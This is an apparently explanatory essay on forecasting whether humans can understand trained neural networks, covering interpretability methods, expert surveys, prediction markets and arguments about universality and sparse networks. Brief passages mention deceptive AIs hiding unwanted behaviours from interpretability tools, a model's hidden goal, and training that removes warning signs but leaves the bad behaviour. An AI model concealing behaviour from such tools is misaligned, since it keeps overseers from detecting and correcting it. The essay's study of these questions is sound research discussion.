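# How to forecast whether humans can understand trained neural networks

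## What it would mean to understand a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Chatbots, image classifiers and many spam filters are neural networks. Developers write a training procedure that automatically adjusts the numbers used in these steps until the network performs well, rather than writing the rules by which it tells a cat from a dog or continues a sentence. As a result, they often cannot say why the network works. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged in 2025 that developers do not understand their own AI systems, and called this almost unprecedented in the history of technology.

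Interpretability is the field that tries to explain in human terms what a trained network computes. Experts disagree about how far it can get. Their disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what it would mean to understand a network.

### From training code to trained network

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are weights, and each weight determines how strongly one part of the network affects another. The best-known of these parts is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The numbers that neurons pass on are called activations. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

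Training also requires a number to reduce, called the loss. For a language model, which is a network that predicts text, the loss is the average surprise per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, measured in bits for base 2 and in nats for natural logarithms. A probability of one half gives a surprise of one bit, one quarter gives two bits, and certainty gives zero. At each step, the training procedure calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this step many times. Nothing in the standard procedure favours parameters that a person could make sense of.

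Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network consists of millions of weights. Practitioners understand the code and teach it to students, but they understand the weights far less well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) makes a comparison with a gardener who has watered a tomato plant and weeded around it but has no idea how the plant works.

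*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the obstacle to understanding trained networks is complexity, not opacity. A researcher with access to a network can record every weight, activation and loss value, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain. But a complete record of these numbers shows only what the network will output for a given input, which anyone could find by running the program. It does not show which other inputs the network would treat the same way, or why. Lillicrap and Kording had every weight of such networks available and still could not say how one of them classifies an image as a cat.

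Even tiny networks can be hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) trains such networks on tasks like finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. *AlgZoo* (2026) reports that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand one of these networks, which has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another, whose 432 parameters would fit on a single printed page, and failed.

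### Features, circuits, ablation and superposition

One way to study a network is to watch what it does with different inputs, but this can miss faults that those inputs don't expose. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on any test made of similar pictures. Mechanistic interpretability tries to catch such faults by studying a network's internal parts and how they cause its behaviour.

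A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that stands for something. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the example of a curve detector, which responds to images that contain a curve. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the pattern change the network's behaviour in the matching way. Without that requirement, a researcher could apply the label "curve detector" to a pattern that accompanies curves but plays no part in the output.

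A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes one that chooses the closing quotation mark in a network trained on Python code. In Python, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component, which moves information between places in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to where the closing mark belongs. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

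Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network to test an explanation of its behaviour. Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside their circuits at its average activation, and the networks could still perform the tasks. When they ablated the circuits instead, performance collapsed. They put their explanation of another circuit to a harder test. They had concluded that it measures how deeply Python lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, which implies that a longer list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, even in ordinary networks of similar ability that the researchers had not analysed. A successful prediction of this kind is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram, because a wrong diagram would probably have led to a wrong prediction.

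In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Two neurons, for example, could hold three features (say "dog", "invoice" and "Paris") as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the overlap would do little harm if the features rarely occurred together. Superposition would explain why single neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things. If it is common, individual neurons show mixtures of features, and researchers have to find the directions before they can separate them. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons with several unrelated roles can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

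### Four things a forecast may be about

The question "Will people ever understand trained networks?" has at least four readings, and a sensible person can answer them differently:

- (a) One person can explain all of a network's performance.
- (b) People can answer any specific question about a network, given time.
- (c) People understand a network well enough for particular uses.
- (d) People know general laws of how networks learn.

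Tic-tac-toe is a case where (a) is true. There are 255,168 possible games, yet Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough for a player never to lose, so knowing those rules explains the whole performance. Nobody has such a list for Go, although networks play it better than any human. Ambitious interpretability is the aim of explaining a network's workings fully or nearly so, which would mean achieving something like (a) or (b). Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI study, defends that aim in the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* but grants that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding. Gao adds that every existing method currently scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers measure progress with weaker ones.

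The first reply beneath that essay shows how (a) and (b) differ. The critic who wrote it thinks (a) is unattainable because reality is very detailed, networks absorb much of that detail, and no human can hold it all in mind. A weaker goal is (b), where a person holds in mind only the detail needed to answer a given question. The critic thinks this fails too, because being sure of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network upsets it, and that brings all the detail back in. This seems right about certainty, but it is less damaging to a forecaster who would accept answers that merely survive hard testing. The critic's response is that this weaker standard is no longer very ambitious.

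Pragmatic interpretability aims for (c) and judges its work by measurable tasks. Here, even a little understanding can be very useful. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor who learns this knows not to give asthma patients lower priority, even without knowing anything else about how the model works.

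Simon and colleagues want general laws, a "learning mechanics" that predicts broad quantities, such as how a network's performance changes with its size or its training data. They state that the theory should not try to describe everything. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Complete success under (d) could still leave people unable to explain why a particular network gave a particular answer.

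An invented example shows how the readings differ. A mail company runs a spam filter, a network with 50 million parameters that catches 99% of spam. Customers abroad complain that it blocks too much of their legitimate mail. The company's engineers search through the network's activations and find a feature that is active on English with the small mistakes typical of second-language writers. When they ablate it, the filter blocks a quarter as many legitimate messages from those customers and still catches 98.8% of spam. The engineers understand the filter well enough for this purpose, so a forecaster who said yes to (c) was right.

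Now suppose someone asks one of the engineers to explain the whole 99%. She can point to features for disguised links, forged sender names and urgent requests for money, which together would catch perhaps 90% of spam. The other nine points rest on tens of thousands of small regularities, such as the wording of one long-running lottery fraud, a pill seller's trick of putting full stops between letters, and the footer that a certain bulk-mailing program leaves behind. Each is easy to understand once found, but no one could hold them all in mind and no short rule generates them. The same forecaster can therefore answer no to (a) without contradiction. The answer to (b) depends on the standard of proof. Given a week, the engineer could probably trace why the filter blocked a particular message, but she could not be sure that none of the other regularities had played a part. As for (d), the company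 may know that ten times as much training mail halves the error rate, even if it has never examined a feature.

To make a forecasting question resolvable, a forecaster would specify what the understanding is for and how it will be tested. For instance, the question could be whether engineers can name the cause of nine in ten wrongly blocked messages and confirm each cause by ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supports this approach. It argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because describing its behaviour, predicting it on new inputs and controlling it are different goals. However, it adds that researchers can judge objectively how good an explanation is once they have fixed the goal, the inputs and the measure of error.

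### Whose understanding, and of which networks

Lipton divides interpretability methods into two families, one of which, transparency, concerns how a model works. A whole model is transparent if a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A training algorithm is transparent if, for example, one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. The whole-model standard is close to (a), and transparency of the training algorithm belongs with (d). Whether a model meets the whole-model standard depends more on its size than on its type, so a linear formula with a vast number of inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

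After-the-fact explanation, which Lipton calls post hoc, gives useful information about a decision without necessarily showing the mechanism behind it. It may be a sentence of justification, a picture with the influential pixels highlighted, or a list of similar past cases. People explain their own decisions this way, and others accept these explanations although nobody can inspect the brain. They are sometimes wrong to accept them, as with the admissions decisions Lipton mentions, which officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality" but which disguised racial or gender discrimination. Such an explanation can support a yes to (c) for modest uses, but if nobody has checked it against the network's internals, it provides very little evidence about (a) or (b).

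The two families tend to serve different people. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change before applying again, or whether the bank relied on something false. The sender of a blocked email wants to know which line to delete. Neither needs a circuit diagram, but an engineer who must decide whether a filter will still catch next year's fraud may need one. Disputes about whether networks are understandable are mostly about experts, so giving every user a clear reason for every decision would not settle them.

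Some explanations are meant for programs rather than people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the organisation's aim as full understanding by an algorithm. The explanation would be written in a formal language, and another program could use it to calculate how the network will behave. It might be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand, so ARC could fully achieve its aim even if the answer to (a) is no.

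The choice of network matters as much as the choice of reader. The quotation-mark circuit comes from a network that Gao and colleagues designed to be easier to understand by forcing most of its weights to zero during training. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. At the same loss, sparse networks perform simple tasks with circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks. But they are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best systems. The researchers have also tried using a sparse network as a readable stand-in for an existing ordinary one, but so far they have only preliminary results.

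Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, compared sparse and ordinary networks weight by weight. They ablated single weights, had a language model briefly describe the passages where removing each weight changed the predictions, and counted a description as passing only if it held up on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one sparse network and about 10% in another, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks. Even the higher figures overstate how much anyone understands, because passing shows when a weight matters, which is less than knowing what it does. Results from sparse networks bear mainly on whether people will build a capable network that they can read, which is a separate forecast from whether they will learn to read the networks that companies already run.

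### Priors and likelihood ratios

Two terms from probability help to state how such results should change a forecast. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Wet pavements are usually strong evidence that it rained in the night, because they are far more probable after a rainy night than after a dry one. But if a cleaning lorry hoses down the street every morning, wet pavements are almost no evidence of rain.

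The quotation-mark circuit can be either sort of evidence, depending on the claim. It is close to decisive against the view that no computation inside a language model will ever make sense to a person, because if that view were true, researchers should not have found the circuit. It is much weaker evidence for (a). If people could explain every part of a network, researchers would find neat circuits for simple tasks. They would also find them if only the simplest behaviours had neat circuits, especially since Gao and colleagues picked the three tasks they analysed by hand for their apparent simplicity. The evidence is about as probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is near one. Someone who gave (a) a prior of 2% and someone who gave it 60% could agree on all of this, and both should keep roughly the same probability they had before.

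## What experts have predicted

Forecasters have seldom asked whether anyone will understand AI, though they have often asked what it will be able to do. The existing forecasts concern different kinds of understanding, so people who seem to disagree may have answered different questions.

### Whether AI systems will explain themselves

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the largest set of answers. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading venues for AI research. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to find out "the true reasons" for a system's choice. By this they meant that the AI correctly explains how it reached its decision and people can understand the explanation, even if the decision is a bad one.

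Most respondents were pessimistic: 26% said this was very unlikely (below a 10% chance), 35% said unlikely (10–40%), 20% gave it even odds, 15% said likely (60–90%) and 5% said very likely (above 90%).

The question comes closest to (b), people's ability to answer any specific question about a network, but it is about ordinary users and leaves the explaining to the AI. A respondent could expect specialists to become very good at reading networks and still answer "very unlikely", because chatbots will keep telling users plausible stories. Another could answer "likely" while expecting the weights to stay unreadable. Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a poll that reuses the question, *For typical SOTA AI systems in 2028, will it be possible...* ("SOTA" means state-of-the-art). A commenter there worried about the second outcome, in which people would have built an AI that understands itself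 but would not understand it themselves.

This also makes the forecast hard to score. To check an AI system's explanations in 2028, researchers will have to compare them with what happened inside the network, for instance by ablating the supposed cause. If they can't do that reliably, they won't know which respondents were right.

Grace and colleagues also asked a smaller group, about 650 of the respondents, how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was an even chance (40–60%), compared with "unlikely" for 2028. However, the 2043 question set a lower bar, because it asked about only some systems, not typical ones, and did not mention internal decision-making. The same people might have given a higher figure for 2028 with that wording, so the difference may not be due only to fifteen years of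 expected progress.

The survey's results varied greatly with the wording of the question. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the researchers asked about every *occupation*, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two dates are so far apart.

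O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think the survey's design undermines its findings because it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and because asking for probabilities reveals little about how varied or uncertain researchers' views are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and refer readers to a response that discusses the methods of both surveys.

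Their example is a question about human extinction. The complaint about variety applies less well to the 2028 question, because the published answers range from below 10% to above 90%. The complaint about expertise is stronger. Grace and colleagues themselves caution that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill, and many of the respondents had presumably never worked on interpretability.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question about what one thing about AI most worried them. Only 3.8% named the "black box" problem, a category that included interpretability and transparency. This is some evidence of researchers' priorities but almost none of how likely they think it is that humans will understand neural networks, because a researcher can be certain that networks will stay opaque and still worry more about jobs.

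### Whether tools will catch faults

Developers may be able to find faults in a network long before its users can get a true account of its decisions. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much as doctors use MRI scans. Both statements concern (c), understanding that is good enough for a particular use. Only the bet is a forecast, since a company can sensibly set a goal it expects to miss. Amodei gave no percentage for either.

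His optimism came from recent results. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its commercial models using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to split a model's activity into many features, with only a few active at once. Its researchers had also begun to trace circuits, including one in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". In a separate exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some of them using interpretability tools.

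Amodei also gave reasons for caution. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3%. Researchers had found only a small number of the millions of circuits he expected to exist. He also feared that the tools would not be ready in time, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. A forecaster should probably give his bet slightly less weight because the essay is partly an appeal for researchers to join the field, and Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

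Scoring the 2027 goal will take some interpretation. "By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year. More seriously, nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can say what share of them a tool detects. Planting faults, as in Anthropic's exercise, avoids this problem because the developers know how many they planted. If auditors with interpretability tools find 40 of 50 planted faults and auditors who only talk to the model find 38, the tools have added very little. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that training produces by accident.

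*Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of polls for people interested in AI safety, includes the statement that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools. If that is true, a tool could catch most problems and still miss the most important ones. Fifteen researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions had taken the survey before it opened to the public. But the statement has no date and doesn't specify which AIs or tools it covers. One commenter objected that the survey's questions would need much more detail before anyone could give them a probability.

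Revenue is a cruder measure of usefulness. In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a probability. Traders in Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get...* are betting on the most any one company will earn from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. They have put the chance of at least $10 million at 64%, and of at least $100 million at 30%. This question will get an answer, although the market's creator may have to estimate the revenue. Revenue is still an imperfect guide to (c), because customers may buy tools that don't work, and a developer that uses good tools only on its own models may earn nothing from them directly.

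### Whether anyone will understand a whole network

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has publicly changed his mind about how far the field can go. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled that four or five years earlier he had thought it plausible that researchers could say what every neuron does and how they all fit together, or at least "understand everything important" in a network. He had been encouraged by his study of a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. He had examined its weights and found that it used an unexpectedly beautiful algorithm.

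By 2025 he thought this ambition, which lies somewhere between (a) and (b), had not worked out very well. He had come to think networks were too messy, and he no longer saw a realistic way to understand one well enough to guarantee, for example, that it was not being deceptive. But he also thought interpretability had already produced useful results, and he counted an Anthropic exercise in finding a model's hidden goal among the best.

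Nanda had always thought there was a good chance that the ambitious project would fail, so his change of view was not a collapse of confidence. He described the change as going from "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". His probability of near-complete understanding could therefore fall only a little, while his probability of (c) seems to have risen. This also makes his disagreement with Amodei smaller than it looks. A tool that detects most problems does not guarantee that a model has none, so both could be right. Nanda's forecast is harder to score than Amodei's because "medium big deal" is so vague.

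Others have put a date on full understanding. Eric Ho, the founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, predicted in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028. Ho has a commercial reason to be hopeful. On the forum LessWrong, Alex Gibson doubted that there would be "a fully understandable model by 2028", but thought that the attempt would produce helpful ideas. Ho's prediction seems to mean reading networks that already exist. A fully understandable model could instead be one that researchers designed to be readable, like the sparse networks that Gao and colleagues trained, so Gibson doubted that people would manage even this easier task by 2028.

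Manifold's market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, about a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had a price of 33% in April 2026. Under its rules, the market pays out only once the research community broadly agrees that GPT-2 is fully understood, and otherwise stays open indefinitely. Someone who reads only the title would instead take 33% to mean that researchers have explained a third of GPT-2, a mismatch that a commenter noticed. The rules also give sceptics little reason to bet, since they could wait forever to be proved right. Because the market has so few traders and its question is so unclear, the 33% deserves almost no weight as a forecast of (a) or (b).

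### What the scorable questions measure

*By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful...* is a prominent Manifold market run by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. It will resolve as "yes" if Yudkowsky judges that, by that deadline, anyone has found a useful pattern inside a large language model of a kind that was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Finding where a network stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France would not count, because programmers could represent such facts long before 2006. Finding a standard statistical method from that era would not count either. Yudkowsky wants to know whether researchers can understand any of what lets language models do things that older programs could not, such as talk like a person.

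In May 2026 the market's price on Manifold was 26%. More than a year earlier, a trader had bought at 46%. Neither figure is the probability that people will understand language models, because the market would resolve as "yes" if researchers found one truly new pattern and understood nothing else. It would resolve as "no" if they explained an entire network but every part of it used methods known in 2006, even though (a) would then be true of that network. The quotation-mark circuit would almost certainly not count towards a "yes", although it is one of the better-tested explanations.

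In December 2022 Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, and by July 2023 the list showed existing work on 12 of them. Another market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), resolved at 14%, or about 28 problems. The rules counted a problem as solved if the list showed any existing work on it. The result therefore depends on how many people chose to work on the problems and whether anyone updated the list, as well as on how hard the problems were.

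Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* is easier still to score because it is a count of papers from 2021 through 2026. The median forecast is about 7,000. A field can publish that many papers without getting any closer to (a), (b), (c) or (d).

Researchers could put a better question to a regular panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, alongside members of the public and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Four of its rounds covered topics other than interpretability. The first three were on AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. The ninth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was on catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models.

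A new interpretability question could repeat a problem with one of the panel's existing questions. Murphy and colleagues asked respondents to predict whether the average panellist would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that respondents had probably misread this as a request for the probability of each scenario. The organisers corrected the wording in their report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected. A question about whether experts will *agree* that someone understands GPT-2 would have the same weakness, because a forecaster could be sure that nobody will understand it and still expect most experts to say that somebody does.

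## The case that networks contain simple structure people can find

Optimists about interpretability think that much of the apparent mess inside a trained network is simple structure that nobody has recognised yet. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, and a part that helps in one place often helps in others, so networks tend to reuse their parts.
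2. Someone who has learned what a reused part does can recognise it wherever it turns up.
3. Researchers can record and alter everything inside a network, as often as they like.
4. Scientists have often come to understand things that looked hopelessly messy for decades.

If all this is true, people will probably find simple structure that accounts for most of what networks do, given enough time.

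Few people dispute that researchers have excellent access to networks. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, notes that researchers can record every activation and test as many inputs as they like. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference where Olah spoke, says they can also freeze a language model, reset it and repeat an experiment exactly, an advantage over working with mice. But ARC had the same access to its 432-parameter network and still failed to understand it, so the argument depends mostly on the claims about reuse and history.

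### Olah's three claims

The modern version of this view comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. They had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of an image classifier at OpenAI. They expected its connections to be messy, but found that they could read meaningful algorithms off the weights. They went on to make three claims about neural networks in general:

- Features are the fundamental units of networks, and they correspond to directions, meaning combinations of neurons in a layer.
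- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This claim is called universality.

Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative. They modelled the claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong.

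The claim about features holds in a weaker form. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that some concepts correspond to directions, because researchers can detect a concept by measuring activity along a direction and can change a network's behaviour by increasing that activity. But they treat directions as a useful approximation, not a law, because other concepts seem to have more complicated shapes. Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers. Adjusting a single direction can make a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

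The evidence on circuits is less encouraging. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used automated methods to find circuits for six tasks, such as addition and answering science questions, in five ordinary language models. They first looked for circuits made of large components: attention heads, which move information between places in the text, and whole layers of neurons. Different examples of the same task shared many of these components. In the median case, about 89% of an example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's examples.

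However, the same components also appeared in the circuits for other tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second search method. When Li and Subramani looked for circuits made of individual neurons instead, ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another's, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

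So networks do reuse parts, as the optimists' argument requires, but the recurring parts Li and Subramani found are too general to explain much. Knowing that a car needs its engine for every journey doesn't tell anyone how the driver gets to the airport. Li and Subramani also tested feature-level circuits, and their preliminary results were no better. This matters because Olah's circuits consist of features, not neurons or whole layers.

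Two other findings suggest that some published circuits partly reflect how researchers looked for them. Li and Subramani found that two search methods used on the same task produced circuits with less in common than the circuits one of those methods produced for two different tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another, for example when the sentences change from active to passive. These findings don't refute the quotation-mark circuit from the previous sections, which passed much harder tests, but that circuit comes from a network designed to be readable.

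### Whether different networks learn the same things

In 2020 Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality, mainly that a few simple visual features appeared in several image classifiers. Researchers have since tested the claim on modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 8 + 6 = 2. Early work found networks that solve this task by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) then showed that networks with a slightly different design often use another method, and sometimes run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. This looked like a counterexample to universality even on a very simple task.

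McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are all versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each neuron responds only to numbers that roughly share a remainder, and the network combines these responses.

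This description predicted that in deeper networks, the number of features needed would grow no faster than the logarithm of the size of the clock, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed it. Because the prediction could have failed, its success is evidence that the description isn't just so abstract that any two solutions would look the same. The result therefore supports universality at the level of algorithms, though not of individual neurons.

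Barez and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. They think the evidence supports weak universality, in which networks share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation. Strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge, has less support. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a compromise in which two networks can learn the same features but represent them in different directions, so the features match only after a suitable rotation. If so, a researcher who has learned to recognise a feature in one network would have to find the rotation before recognising it in another.

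The best-known evidence for strong universality came from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that networks' representations of the world become more alike as the networks grow, even when one is trained on images and the other on text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that size alone can produce much of this apparent similarity. Some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in a representation, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

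To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between the two networks' inputs many times and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still tended to match in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in how far apart they were. Two maps of a town can likewise show the same next-door neighbours but have different overall shapes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures of neighbours and of overall structure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

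Comparing artificial networks with brains is a more demanding test of universality. Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature first in artificial networks and later in biology would be "extremely strong evidence" for it. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature. These detectors respond to image patches with fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

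Six years later, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) described mouse neurons that "closely" parallel these detectors. They trained a network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to pictures, used it to design images that should excite each neuron, and confirmed the predictions by showing the images to the mice. Many neurons responded most strongly to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and a texture that could shift position in the other. In about 77% of the neurons they analysed for this, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern.

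This supports universality, but "extremely strong" seems too generous. Mice and image classifiers both have to find the edges of objects in similar scenes, so they would probably share some early visual features. It is much less clear that two language models share the features they use to answer questions about tax law.

### Gao's defence of full understanding

Universality also matters for Leo Gao's argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, and thinks deep understanding is more likely to remain useful when they do. People who know why a safety method works can judge which changes to a system would break it. Working without that knowledge is like fixing a software bug by changing vaguely relevant settings until it goes away, with no idea when it will return.

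This is a good reason to want deep understanding, but knowledge of today's networks will apply to future ones only if they work in similar ways. Barez and colleagues point out that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one network may not generalise to others.

A commenter who defends Gao gives another reason to aim for a fuller understanding of networks. Pragmatic methods often find a warning sign of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which can produce networks that behave just as badly without showing the sign. Developers who understood the network more fully might be able to correct the cause instead.

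Gao describes two kinds of test that such an understanding would have to pass. In one, researchers write down when each feature should be active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from these explanations, and check that the network performs as well as before. In the other, causal scrubbing, they swap in activations from other inputs wherever their explanation implies this should make no difference. Every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. One plausible reason is that explanations leave out many small effects, and the errors add up when researchers replace everything at once.

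Gao isn't discouraged by this, because researchers can move to stricter tests as their methods improve, and tests they haven't yet passed let them measure their progress. He compares circuits from 2022 and 2025 as evidence. The 2022 circuit explained how a language model completes "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out other kinds of component. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is harder because the newer circuits come from sparse networks, but he guesses that the methods will extend to existing networks.

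Gao proposes next building an interpretable GPT-1, a readable network to match the language model that OpenAI released in 2018. He thinks researchers could do this by designing better measures of interpretability and improving their networks on those measures. They might also find recurring patterns that would help them build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to interpret a model at the level of GPT-3, which they think could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition.

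Researchers are still far from fully understanding even sparse networks. Gao says that randomly chosen neurons and connections in these networks are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Even among the nonzero weights that strongly affect predictions, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe at most 20–30% in sparse networks, compared with 0–3% in ordinary ones. The critic from the first section adds that when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, which makes it harder to tell what the removed part did.

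An interpretable GPT-1 seems a reasonable research goal, but Gao gives no date or probability for it and acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible. Success would show that people can understand every part of a network that writes passable English. Like other results from sparse networks, it would mainly raise the forecast probability that people will *build* understandable systems.

### Replies to sceptics

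Some optimists argue that networks can be both powerful and readable because brains already come surprisingly close. Evolution didn't select for brains that are easy to interpret, yet neuroscientists with crude electrodes found regions whose stimulation animals experience as rewarding. AI developers have put little effort into making networks readable, so designers who tried should be able to do better than evolution. For instance, they could measure how much a network's confidence in a fact falls when they suppress the neurons linked to that fact, then look for designs that make this drop larger without reducing performance.

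This argument has three weaknesses. Finding a place to intervene is much less than knowing how the mechanism works. Training a network on one measure of readability might improve its score without making it easier to understand. Brains may also be readable because of constraints that ordinary networks lack, such as the need to limit long connections and to survive injury. Designers could impose similar constraints, as Gao's team did with sparse weights, but so far this has made networks much less efficient.

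In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people "designed and built". He is answering skeptics who think that good performance and interpretability inevitably conflict, or that explanations of complex systems must become too complex to use.

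This is a good argument against giving up, but a weaker one for expecting success. Sceptics think we will fail to understand the weights, which people did not design. Biologists' determination also doesn't show how much of a cell they will eventually explain.

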